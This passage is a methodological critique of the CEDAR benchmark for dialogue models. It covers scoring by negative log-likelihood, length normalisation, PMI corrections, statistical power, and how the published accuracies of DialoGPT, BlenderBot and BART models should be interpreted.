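This prior probability depends only partly on grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat the probability of a string as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the string expresses that message grammatically. The likelihood of the message can outweigh the grammar. GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

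To test grammar, linguists therefore compare sentences that have nearly the same message and differ mainly in grammar. Attribution probing is harder because it would need two explanations that are equally grammatical and equally probable in advance, and that differ only in how well they explain the response. Logical corruptions leave the grammar mostly intact, but changing a sentence's meaning also changes how often people say it.

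### Do real models obey Bayes' rule?

The derivation assumes that all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. But a tester gets them from separate inputs, in which the response and the explanation appear in different orders and only one input contains "Why?". *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the total probability of a text does not depend on the order in which a model predicts its tokens, if all the model's conditional probabilities are correct. However, training in one order does not explicitly teach a model the conditional probabilities for another.

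Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely models follow the rule in this ratio form. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". They took the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to this sentence after each name. Under Bayes' rule, the sentence should shift the odds between the two names by that ratio.

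They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The models came from five families and had up to about 15 billion parameters. The expected and actual shifts went in the same direction in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. The correlation between the two was 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally did better. The actual shifts were also too small, with slopes of 0.30 to 0.48 against the expected shifts, where a perfectly consistent model would have a slope of 1.

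CEDAR tested DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, among other models. In the study by Imran and colleagues, a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters got the direction right in 64 per cent of cases, and one with 1.6 billion did so in 68 per cent. If DialoGPT is similar, inference and attribution probing could disagree on many pairs even when the explanations have equal prior probability. The Bayes equation explains why the two scores should differ, but it can't be used to calculate one from the other.

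### Accuracy and average difference

Pair accuracy measures how often the valid explanation wins, while the mean NLL difference also reflects the size of each win or loss. The two measures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the valid explanation wins by 0.02 in six out of ten pairs and loses by 0.05 in the other four. The pair accuracy is 0.6, which is better than guessing, but the mean difference is −0.008. In the first version of the paper, BlenderBot, another dialogue model, had an average accuracy of 0.57 and an average difference of −0.03 for complete corruptions in inference probing.

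An accuracy above 0.5 means that the median difference is positive. If the mean difference is still negative, the losses are rarer than the wins but larger on average. It then makes sense to look at the individual pairs, since a few unusual explanations may have caused the result.

Zhou and colleagues interpret a mean difference near zero as a sign that the model is not confident. The model could also have strong preferences that cancel out, for example if half the pairs have a difference of +0.5 and the other half −0.5. The spread of the differences would distinguish the two cases, but the mean and accuracy don't measure it.

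Small departures from 0.5 can also be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p over n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that guesses, this is 0.5/√n. With 100 pairs, its accuracy will fall between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.55 is only weak evidence that a model isn't guessing.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference of a given size. Applied to one model and a fixed baseline of 0.5, it becomes

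n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785

With this many pairs, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 0.55 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The published version of CEDAR has 1,560 valid explanations, which is more than enough for results on the whole collection. The first version had about 620, which gives a chance of roughly 70 per cent. Splitting the 1,560 evenly over the four dialogue collections would leave 390 each and lower the chance to about 50 per cent, so small measured differences between the collections are weak evidence of real ones.

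These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but some dialogues supply several valid explanations, and each explanation appears in several corrupted forms. Pooling the three logical corruptions could give up to 4,680 pairs, but they would come from only 1,560 explanations. For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related items having similar scores. In one reading test with many questions on each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

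A test with enough pairs can reliably detect even a small effect. With 10,000 independent pairs, a tester could be almost certain that a model with a true accuracy of 0.55 does better than guessing, although the model would still give the damaged explanation the better score in 45 per cent of pairs.

### What dividing by length does

In inference probing, both measurements use the same response and therefore the same n, so dividing by n doesn't change which explanation makes the response more likely. In a mean over many dialogues, however, it gives short responses more weight than long ones with the same likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2, for example, gives a difference of 0.23 per token for a three-token response but only 0.023 for a thirty-token response.

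In attribution probing, dividing each explanation's total by its length can change which one scores best. The valid event explanation in the house dialogue has 12 words, its negation has 14, and the version with dropped words has 8. The invented numbers below treat each word as one token. The total is the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities, so a lower total means a more probable string.

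| Explanation | Tokens | Total | NLL (total divided by tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 12 | 24.0 | 2.00 |
| Negated | 14 | 26.6 | 1.90 |
| Dropped | 8 | 20.0 | 2.50 |

Here the valid explanation is about 13 times as probable as the negated one, but the negated one has a lower per-token NLL because its extra words, "does not", are easy to predict and lower its average. When the corruption drops words, the damaged explanation is more probable as a whole because it is shorter, but the valid one has the lower per-token NLL. The Bayes equation applies to the totals, so per-token attribution scores depart from it whenever the two explanations differ in length.

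Without the division, shorter strings would again have an advantage simply because they have fewer tokens. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which one answer option, "moves", is a single token and another, "stays still", is three, so "moves" would be favored without a correction.

But dividing by length may overcorrect. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of 1,450 sentences with people's acceptability ratings. In every model tested, simple division by length made long sentences look too acceptable compared with short ones. If the same is true of explanations, CEDAR's scores slightly overrate negated explanations and slightly underrate those with dropped words. Swapped, shuffled and reversed explanations have about as many tokens as the original, so length matters little for them.

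### Correcting for how common a string is

The same problem arises in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question asking what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The best option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", an equally sensible answer that isn't listed. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so another option, "puddle", can end up with a higher probability. The paper's title refers to the way different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

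Their correction compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability after a short neutral text:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral text)

This is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more probable one thing becomes when another is present. For a question about why a bar closed, the neutral text is the word "because". A rare answer can score well if the question makes it much more probable than "because" alone does.

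PMI gave the best or joint best accuracy on more than 60 per cent of the 16 test sets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It did badly on HellaSwag, where the largest GPT-3 scored 53.5 per cent with PMI and 77.2 per cent with the average log probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues think this is because many wrong options in HellaSwag are strange regardless of what comes before them. PMI removes this clue. That would be an advantage for CEDAR, where the aim is to stop garbled explanations from losing merely because they are garbled.

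They also tried a second solution, which amounts to switching from attribution to inference probing. They reversed COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In the original, the model reads "The bar closed because" and the tester scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads "It was crowded so" and, separately, "It was 3 AM so", and the tester scores "the bar closed" after each.

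The reversed version is much less sensitive to wording. In the original, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer about 55 times less probable, although both times are equally good reasons. In the reversed version, the same change barely affected the probability that the bar closed. Raw probability, average per-token probability and PMI also gave identical accuracies in the reversed version, because they differ only in how they compare different strings.

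Reversal did not always improve accuracy. On raw probability, it raised the smallest GPT-2 from 61.0 to 63.2 per cent but lowered the largest GPT-3 from 85.2 to 83.6. The largest GPT-3 reached 89.2 per cent with PMI on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions are less natural English. Scoring a single string removes one source of error, but clumsy input can add another, and CEDAR's explanations are clumsier than COPA's sentences.

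For attribution probing, the corrected score of an explanation would be

log P(E | H, R) − log P(E | H)

Taking the difference between the corrected scores of E and E' removes the prior term from the Bayes equation and leaves the log of the response ratio. Corrected attribution probing would therefore give the same result as inference probing in a perfectly consistent model, but in a real model it would be a second, noisier estimate of the same quantity. It could still help explain odd results. In the first version of the paper, for example, DialoGPT gave the negated explanation the better attribution score in about two thirds of the pairs, and the correction would show whether the negated sentences were more probable from the start.

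Choosing the neutral text is the difficult part. A tester could remove the response and keep "Why?", but the question would then refer to the other speaker's news about the buyer. Removing "Why?" as well would make the explanation look like Casey's reply. *Consistency Without Alignment* reports that an earlier neutral prompt was wrong because it omitted the list of options, and a model's prior probabilities for the options depend on that list and its length.

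It is also unclear how much of the prior to subtract. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which ranks possible diagnoses for a patient's report, multiplies the prior term by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 leaves the bias towards common diagnoses in place, and a weight above 1 can penalise common diagnoses even when they are correct. The project uses a weight of 1, which is what Bayes' rule implies.

Research on acceptability ratings suggests a lower weight for a related correction. A standard formula takes a sentence's log probability under the model, subtracts the log probability it would have if each word depended only on its overall frequency, and divides by length. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the best weight on the frequency term was below 1 for every model and tended to fall as models got larger, because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. *LLM and Human Modes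 of Representation* (2026) reports that for some later models, correcting for length alone works better than also correcting for frequency. These results show that a correction that suits one model can be too strong for another, but they don't establish the right weight for CEDAR, because word frequency is a cruder baseline than P(E | H).

PMI also does not always help current models. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested it on six models. It helped when the models had not seen the answer options, as in attribution probing. It generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options.

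They also point out that PMI penalises "popular" answers, which are right for many different questions. In the house dialogue, Casey's wish to sell would explain "I'm so happy", "What a relief" and "When can they sign?" equally well. This makes its probability before the reply high, so the PMI correction would lower its score even though it explains the actual reply well.

Researchers have not settled on one scoring method. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw log-likelihood for one benchmark, log-likelihood divided by the number of characters for five, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) for three.

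Well-chosen test items can make the correction unnecessary. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) has 4,374 items, each with two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The target that places the piano on Ali's right should be more probable after the left turn, and the target that places it on Ali's left should be more probable after the right turn. Each comparison scores the same target under both contexts, as in inference probing, so it doesn't matter how common the target is.

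The second target adds a check that CEDAR lacks. A context that made all later text more probable would score higher on both targets, so the model would fail one of the comparisons. A dialogue version would need a second response for which the damaged explanation is the better reason. For example, "The speaker did not want to sell the house" is a poor reason for "I'm so happy" on hearing about a buyer, but a good one for "Please tell them it's not for sale". A model that uses the reason should give the first response a higher probability after the original explanation and the second a higher probability after the damaged one. This check works for some damaged explanations that state a different fact, but not for shuffled explanations, which are not good reasons for any response.

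## What the test found in dialogue models

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues ran CEDAR on eight models, and none came close to people at telling valid explanations from logically corrupted ones. Most were much better at telling valid explanations from scrambled ones, especially in attribution probing. The paper concludes that the models miss the logical link between explanation and response, but the figures support this less evenly than it implies. Several averages are well below 0.5, and others combine very high and very low scores.

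### The models and the human check

Two of the models are versions of GPT-2, which processes its input from left to right as one continuous text. One, DialoGPT, was trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. The other was trained on TopicalChat, a collection of conversations in which each input includes a sentence of background knowledge that the reply needs to use.

BlenderBot, BART-base and BART-large are sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder generates the output. BlenderBot is a dialogue system, and BART is a general-purpose model first trained to restore damaged text. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of DialoGPT and both BART models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on dialogues from the four collections that the test pairs came from.

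For comparison, people judged the pairs from 5 per cent of the dialogues. They always chose the valid explanation over a completely corrupted one and scored 0.9 to 1.0 against logical corruptions, although they scored lower on swapped explanations in the first version.

Five per cent of 1,200 is only 60 dialogues, or about 15 per collection. If each dialogue counts once, a perfect score on 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent. That is still far above most of the models' scores against logical corruptions, so the small sample doesn't undermine the main comparison.

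### Inference probing: the effect on the response

The next table shows how the explanation affected the probability of the response. Each accuracy is an average over the four collections, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model | Logical: pair accuracy | Logical: NLL difference | Complete: pair accuracy | Complete: NLL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.61 (0.57–0.64) | +0.02 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | +0.26 |
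| GPT-2, TopicalChat | 0.50 (0.49–0.50) | 0.00 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) | +0.25 |
| BlenderBot | 0.51 (0.46–0.55) | +0.01 | 0.45 (0.41–0.49) | −0.03 |
| BART-base | 0.56 (0.53–0.60) | +0.11 | 0.41 (0.36–0.43) | −0.27 |
| BART-large | 0.51 (0.48–0.52) | −0.03 | 0.53 (0.49–0.57) | +0.03 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.44 (0.39–0.50) | −0.29 | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | +0.20 |
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) | +0.02 | 0.65 (0.57–0.72) | +0.06 |
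| BART-large, fine-tuned | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) | +0.01 | 0.44 (0.35–0.54) | −0.02 |

The GPT-2 trained on TopicalChat fits the paper's conclusion best. Against logical corruptions, its accuracy was 0.49 or 0.50 on every collection and its mean NLL difference was zero to two decimal places. It scored 0.79 against complete corruptions, so it did respond to some changes in the explanation.

DialoGPT's 0.61 against logical corruptions is too high to be chance, because it is more than eight standard errors above 0.5 with 1,560 valid explanations. But the effect is weak, since an NLL difference of 0.02 makes a ten-token response only about 1.2 times as probable after the valid explanation as after the corrupted one.

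Scrambling the explanation had a larger effect on DialoGPT. The difference of 0.26 makes a ten-token response about 13 times less likely and raises its perplexity by 29 per cent. Sankar and colleagues measured a rise of only half of one per cent when they shuffled the history for their transformer on DailyDialog. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in size and training, but DialoGPT clearly depended on the form of the sentence just before its reply.

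Two models gave responses much more probability after corrupted explanations than after valid ones. With BART-base, a typical ten-token response was about 15 times as probable after a garbled explanation as after the valid one. Fine-tuned DialoGPT had an accuracy of 0.39 and a mean difference of −0.54 against logical corruptions on EmpatheticDialogues. That difference makes a ten-token response about 220 times as probable after the corrupted explanation, the largest shift in either direction on any collection in inference probing.

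Zhou and colleagues describe the NLL differences for logical corruptions as "extremely small", which is fair for most of the models but not for fine-tuned DialoGPT. That model's output changed a great deal when the explanation changed, so the insensitivity principle doesn't apply to it, but it still failed because the change was in the wrong direction.

### Attribution probing: the probability of the explanation

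When the explanation was the text under test, the gap between the two kinds of corruption was much wider:

| Model | Logical: pair accuracy | Logical: NLL difference | Complete: pair accuracy | Complete: NLL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.48 (0.46–0.49) | −0.02 | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | +2.05 |
| GPT-2, TopicalChat | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | +0.09 | 0.97 (0.96–0.97) | +2.92 |
| BlenderBot | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) | +0.05 | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | +0.58 |
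| BART-base | 0.42 (0.39–0.44) | −0.14 | 0.51 (0.50–0.52) | +0.08 |
| BART-large | 0.41 (0.40–0.42) | −0.18 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | +1.38 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.44 (0.41–0.47) | −0.03 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | +2.38 |
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 0.37 (0.36–0.37) | −0.16 | 0.65 (0.58–0.77) | +0.38 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | 0.37 (0.35–0.41) | −0.24 | 0.61 (0.45–0.83) | +0.44 |

A difference of 2.05 per token makes an intact twelve-token explanation about 45 billion times as probable as the garbled version. Zhou and colleagues expected a large gap because these models learned to produce natural sentences. The gap largely reflects the prior term in the Bayes equation, so it is weak evidence about whether the models respond to valid reasons.

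BlenderBot usually distinguished intact explanations from garbled ones when generating them, but its responses did not depend on which one it had read. It gave the intact explanation a higher probability than the garbled one in 85 per cent of pairs, yet its response was more probable after the intact explanation in only 45 per cent.

### Scores below one half

Zhou and colleagues summarise the accuracies against logical corruptions as "around 50-60%" in both directions. In inference probing, 21 of the 32 scores (eight models on four collections) are between 0.50 and 0.60. In attribution probing, only eight are in that range, all from BlenderBot and the TopicalChat model, and the other 24 are below 0.50.

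Many of the 32 attribution scores are too low to be due to chance. With about 390 explanations per collection, a model that guessed at random would score between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95 per cent of the time. Eighteen of the scores are below 0.45, and the lowest is 0.35.

If the difference between two explanations did not affect a model's probabilities, the model would favour each about equally often. A model that is wrong in 65 per cent of pairs must be distinguishing between them and favouring the corrupted one more often. Reversing all its choices would make it right in 65 per cent of pairs.

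Psychologists use the same logic to catch people who fake a disability. In a forced-choice test, the examinee repeatedly picks one of two answers. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that people with a genuine impairment score at chance, while fakers who avoid the correct answer score below it. A score well below chance is equally strong evidence that a language model can tell the options apart, although the model isn't faking anything. Orthey and colleagues also point out that many fakers escape detection by deliberately answering at random, so even a score at chance doesn't prove that the information is missing.

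Low scores of this kind also occur in tests of grammar. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) notes that neural networks sometimes favour an incorrect generalisation so strongly that their accuracy falls close to zero, so a rise to 50 per cent is then an improvement. The models it tested sometimes scored 0 or 100 per cent on narrower sets of test items, giving an overall score of around 50 per cent.

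The "around 50-60%" figure therefore covers two kinds of failure. The TopicalChat model's inference scores look like real insensitivity to the logical corruptions. The BARTs' attribution scores reflect a steady preference for corrupted explanations, so those models do respond to the corruptions, but in the wrong direction.

### What the averages hide

The published paper breaks down attribution probing by type of corruption for four models, pooling the four collections:

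| Model | Swapped | Negated | Incorrect | Shuffled | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BlenderBot | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| BART-base | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| BART-large | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Negation accounts for all the below-chance averages in these four models. BART-large gave the negated explanation a higher probability than the valid one in 81 per cent of pairs, BART-base in 76 per cent and DialoGPT in 69 per cent. Without the negated explanations, the four models average between 0.51 and 0.56 on the other two logical corruptions, which matches the paper's summary. Zhou and colleagues mention the preference for negated explanations as a possible bias, in a paragraph on corner cases. But negated explanations make up a third of the logical corruptions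 and determine whether several of the averages fall above or below 0.5.

The scores on incorrect explanations are the strongest evidence against the models. Both sentences in each pair follow the same template, but people had accepted only one. All four models scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Some of the rejected explanations gave decent reasons but had another fault. This would pull the scores towards 0.5, but probably not this close.

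DialoGPT and BlenderBot did a little better on swapped explanations, scoring 0.61 and 0.59. A swap leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so these two models were responding to order. The BART models scored 0.47 and 0.49.

BART-base averaged 0.51 against complete corruptions, but its choices were not random, since no single type of corruption produced a score near 0.5. It favoured the valid explanation over one with missing words in 83 per cent of pairs, but favoured shuffled and reversed explanations over the valid one in about two thirds.

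The first version of the paper, unlike the published one, has such a breakdown for inference probing, based on 400 dialogues. It shows that a model's score on the same corruption can depend on the direction of the test. DialoGPT scored 0.72 on negated explanations in inference probing, where the negation usually made the response less probable, as it should. It scored 0.34 in attribution probing, where it usually gave the negated explanation a higher probability than the original.

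DialoGPT's score of 0.72 on negated explanations, from about 620 pairs, is about eleven standard errors above chance. Its response therefore did depend on whether the explanation was negated, but averaging over the three corruptions hides this. If it scored about the same on negation in the published version, its overall score of 0.61 implies an average of only about 0.55 on swapped and incorrect explanations.

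BlenderBot scored 0.30 on dropped words in the first version's inference probing, meaning that removing 30 per cent of the words in the explanation made its response more probable in 70 per cent of pairs. Its average over the three complete corruptions was 0.57, so it must have averaged about 0.7 on the other two.

The published version used a larger and more strictly checked set of explanations, which moved BlenderBot's average on the same measure to 0.45, on the other side of chance. Because the average can cross chance when the test items change, it is a poor guide to how the model responds to any particular corruption.

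### Four attempts to explain the failure

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the low scores could have a cause other than a lack of common sense, such as the models never having seen input in this format. They fine-tuned BART-base on half of the verified explanations (780), formatted exactly as in the two tests, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy against logical corruptions was about 60 per cent in both directions.

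This makes it unlikely that the strange format was BART-base's only problem. But BART-base improved more than the paper's phrase "still around 60%" implies. It started at 42% in attribution probing, so it gained about 18 points.

Zhou and colleagues recognise that the gain from fine-tuning need not reflect any grasp of reasons. None of the valid explanations contains a negated connective, so the model could learn that phrases like "does not cause" never appear in valid explanations. Learning only this would raise BART-base's score on negated explanations from 0.24 to 1.00 and its average over the logical corruptions to 0.67, which is higher than the average it achieved. Zhou and colleagues also allow that more training data might help. Every explanation in the training half was valid, so the model never had to learn that a bad explanation should make a response less likely.

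The GPT-2 trained on TopicalChat avoids that shortcut. It had been trained to base its reply on an extra sentence, but had not seen CEDAR's explanations. Its inference score of 0.50 against logical corruptions is strong evidence that a model can be trained to use additional input and still not respond to its logic. Zhou and colleagues say it did about as well as DialoGPT, but it scored 11 points lower in inference probing and 8 points higher in attribution probing.

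This check doesn't show whether training on TopicalChat teaches the model to work out whether one event caused another, since a model can use background knowledge just by borrowing its names and facts. The average may also hide opposite effects from different types of corruption, because the breakdown by type doesn't include this model.

The check on model size compares BART-base with BART-large, which has about three times as many parameters. Against logical corruptions, BART-large scored lower than BART-base, with 0.51 versus 0.56 in inference probing and 0.41 versus 0.42 in attribution probing. It improved substantially only against complete corruptions in attribution probing, where the score rose from 0.51 to 0.91. Nearly all of that gain came from shuffled and reversed explanations, so the extra parameters evidently helped the model recognise ungrammatical text.

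The paper's abstract says that increasing model size does not lead to an understanding of common sense. A single pair of models can't support such a general claim. The comparison shows only that moving from BART-base to BART-large was not enough to produce that understanding.

The last check was in-domain fine-tuning. Models trained on Reddit or general text might do badly simply because the test dialogues are different. Zhou and colleagues say they found no significant differences after training on dialogues from the test collections, and that fine-tuning sometimes hurt. The changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

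| Model | Inference, logical | Inference, complete | Attribution, logical | Attribution, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | −17 | −8 | −3 | +2 |
| BART-base | +3 | +24 | −5 | +13 |
| BART-large | 0 | −10 | −4 | −30 |

Several of these differences are much larger than sampling noise, which is about two or three points for averages of this size. But the only gain against logical corruptions is three points, so a mismatch between training and test dialogues is unlikely to explain the failure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models learned statistical patterns in the dialogues and relied less on reasoning, if they had relied on it at all.

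Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogues may have made CEDAR's explanations even more unfamiliar to the models, because such dialogues contain no sentences like "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy". The large negative NLL difference of fine-tuned DialoGPT would fit this guess, since a few very odd inputs could shift the mean a lot.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have rerun these pairs on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the scores above describe models from 2021 and aren't estimates for current ones. The one published reuse, in *Think Before You Speak* (2021), tested another model from that period, which was trained to state background knowledge before replying. The explanations are in the CEDAR paper's supplementary material, although in May 2026 the project page still marked its links to the paper and code as "coming up soon".

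The most similar newer tests ask a model for a verdict or a single word, so they measure whether it can recognise a good reason, not whether a reason changes the probability of its reply. *ACCESS* (2025), which builds on the GLUCOSE data, turns CEDAR's swap into a question. The prompt names two events and asks the model to work out step by step whether the first caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither.

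In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) tested 21 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,008 school exam questions. Each question pairs an assertion with a possible reason, and they asked the models to answer yes or no to whether the reason explains the assertion. One biology question pairs the assertion that the cerebellum controls movement and posture with the reason that the medulla regulates coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

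When both statements were true, the best models were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for always answering yes. No model scored above 0.55 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. The models were better at rejecting a reason when one of the statements was false, and the strongest did so in about nine cases out of ten.

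Model size mattered more here than in the comparison of the two BARTs. The smallest Qwen-2.5 model scored 0.01 on the correlation measure, while the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models both scored 0.55. The kind of error also changed with size. The smallest LLaMA-3 model accepted only 12 per cent of the correct explanations, while the largest accepted 85 per cent of them but also 36 per cent of the true statements that explained nothing.

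Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to a confusion of similarity in meaning with causation. Their figures support this, but only weakly. The non-explanations that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity to the assertion of 0.580, against 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. That gap is less than half a standard deviation, so similarity can explain only some of the mistakes. The 21 models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

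Models performed much better on a simpler task in a second test. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had models fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ____ to join the team". The right word here is "unable", but changing "so" to "yet" makes it "able", and changing "breaks" to "did not break" reverses the answer again. A model can't succeed just by learning that "so" goes with "able", because the answer also depends on what the person did.

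Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and Mistral-7B 0.80. The test set had only 30 hand-checked samples, and its sentences state the logical relation explicitly, whereas a listener in CEDAR's dialogues has to infer it.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also ran models on a sentence with "so" and replaced the internal state at that word with the state from the matching "yet" sentence. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, this could change the model's answer from the correct word to the wrong one. The answer therefore depended on the connective, which is the part of the sentence that CEDAR's negation changes.

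## Other causes of the same scores

Zhou and colleagues attributed dialogue models' near-chance scores to a failure to connect reasons with replies. Repeated words, the word "not", or a reply that was easy to predict anyway can also narrow or widen the gap between two scores. More fundamentally, a reader who understood everything might not show the preference that CEDAR counts as correct.

### What a competent reader would predict

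Both the valid explanation and the version with its two halves swapped include the claim that the speaker is happy. Someone who believes either version has most of the information needed to predict the reply "I'm so happy".

Let B stand for Casey being happy, and assume that the explanation affects the reply only by changing how likely B is. Then

P(R | H, E) = P(B | H, E) × P(R | H, B) + P(not B | H, E) × P(R | H, not B)

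Suppose a happy Casey gives this three-token reply with probability 0.06 and an unhappy Casey with probability 0.001. The table uses these invented numbers for an ideal reader who believes everything in the explanation.

| Corrupted explanation | P(B) after the valid explanation | P(B) after the corrupted one | Response ratio | NLL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Negated, meaning that Casey is happy for another reason | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
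| Negated, meaning that the buyer left Casey cold | 1 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| "Casey did not want to sell the house", compared with "Casey wanted to sell the house" | 0.95 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 0.70 |

An ideal reader would get the same score on the swapped explanation as a model that ignores explanations. The negated explanation is ambiguous, so the expected difference depends on which meaning the reader picks. Even CEDAR's example of an incorrect explanation, "I am in a house causes I am so happy", asserts that the speaker is happy.

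Human readers might trust a whole explanation less if it contained a sentence as odd as "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house", so a small preference for the valid version would be reasonable. DialoGPT's average difference of 0.02 therefore looks less like a failure. The TopicalChat model may have scored at chance because it ignored the explanation, but a model that treated every version as true would score much the same.

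The human scores from the first version of the paper record only which explanation made more sense, so they don't show whether a model should respond to the swap. A person can find the swapped explanation nonsensical and still expect Casey to be happy. A fairer baseline would show people the history with a single explanation and have them choose between "I'm so happy" and something like "What a shame". If swapping the explanation doesn't change people's choices, there is no reason to require it to change a model's probabilities.

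This objection applies only to inference probing. A competent speaker who says "I'm so happy" and is asked "Why?" would not answer that finding a buyer does not cause the happiness. BART-large usually gave that kind of answer the higher probability, and the reader's knowledge of B does not explain why.

The last row of the table shows a remedy, which is to leave the response out of the explanation and state only the reason. The reader then has to work out how Casey feels, and a competent reader should show a large difference.

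### The score without an explanation

A corrupted explanation can take away a benefit only if the valid one brought a benefit. In the house dialogue, the other speaker has just announced the buyer, and a model may give "I'm so happy" a high probability on that basis alone. CEDAR's main results compare one explanation with another and include no score for the response given only the history. Without it, very different situations produce the same NLL difference, as these invented values show:

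| What happens | No explanation | Valid explanation | Corrupted explanation | NLL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation adds nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both versions help equally | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both versions get in the way | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Only the valid version helps | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

In the first row, the dialogue is a poor test item because the valid reason gave no benefit that corruption could remove. The second row suggests that the model responds to something the two versions share, such as their topic. CEDAR's clumsy template could explain the third, since it may disturb a dialogue model whatever the sentence claims. Only the fourth row shows the pattern that the test is meant to detect.

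Later research on how a prompt affects a model's output includes this baseline. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) scored sentences with and without an added statement in the prompt, using the average log probability per token, which is CEDAR's NLL with the sign reversed. In one experiment, adding an opinion on a social issue raised the score of the opposite opinion on the same issue by roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest models of each family and by 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest. A shared topic can therefore raise the score of a text that the statement contradicts. These increases are much larger than the differences of a few hundredths that CEDAR found for most models.

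An added sentence can also lower a model's accuracy. When Liu and Chu put a true but unhelpful statement such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4 to 44.7 per cent. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 79.2 to 73.0 per cent.

A second baseline would help separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of adding any sentence. The tester could insert a valid explanation from a different dialogue, written in the same template. If the generator scores no better with the right explanation than with the borrowed one, the right explanation's content isn't helping.

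### Copying

CEDAR's explanations usually contain part of the response, and language models tend to repeat what they have read. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a sentence or a single word before a question and recorded the probability that the model would answer with a word from the added text. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became a more probable answer when it was placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could multiply these by 10 to 100.

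Liu and Chu found the same tendency for whole sentences. Across six models, including a factual statement in the prompt raised its log probability as a continuation by 2.02 per token. This makes each token about 7.5 times as probable, and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as probable. The effect was weaker in larger models but still strong. In the Qwen3 family, the gain for an opinion statement fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in one about fifty times its size.

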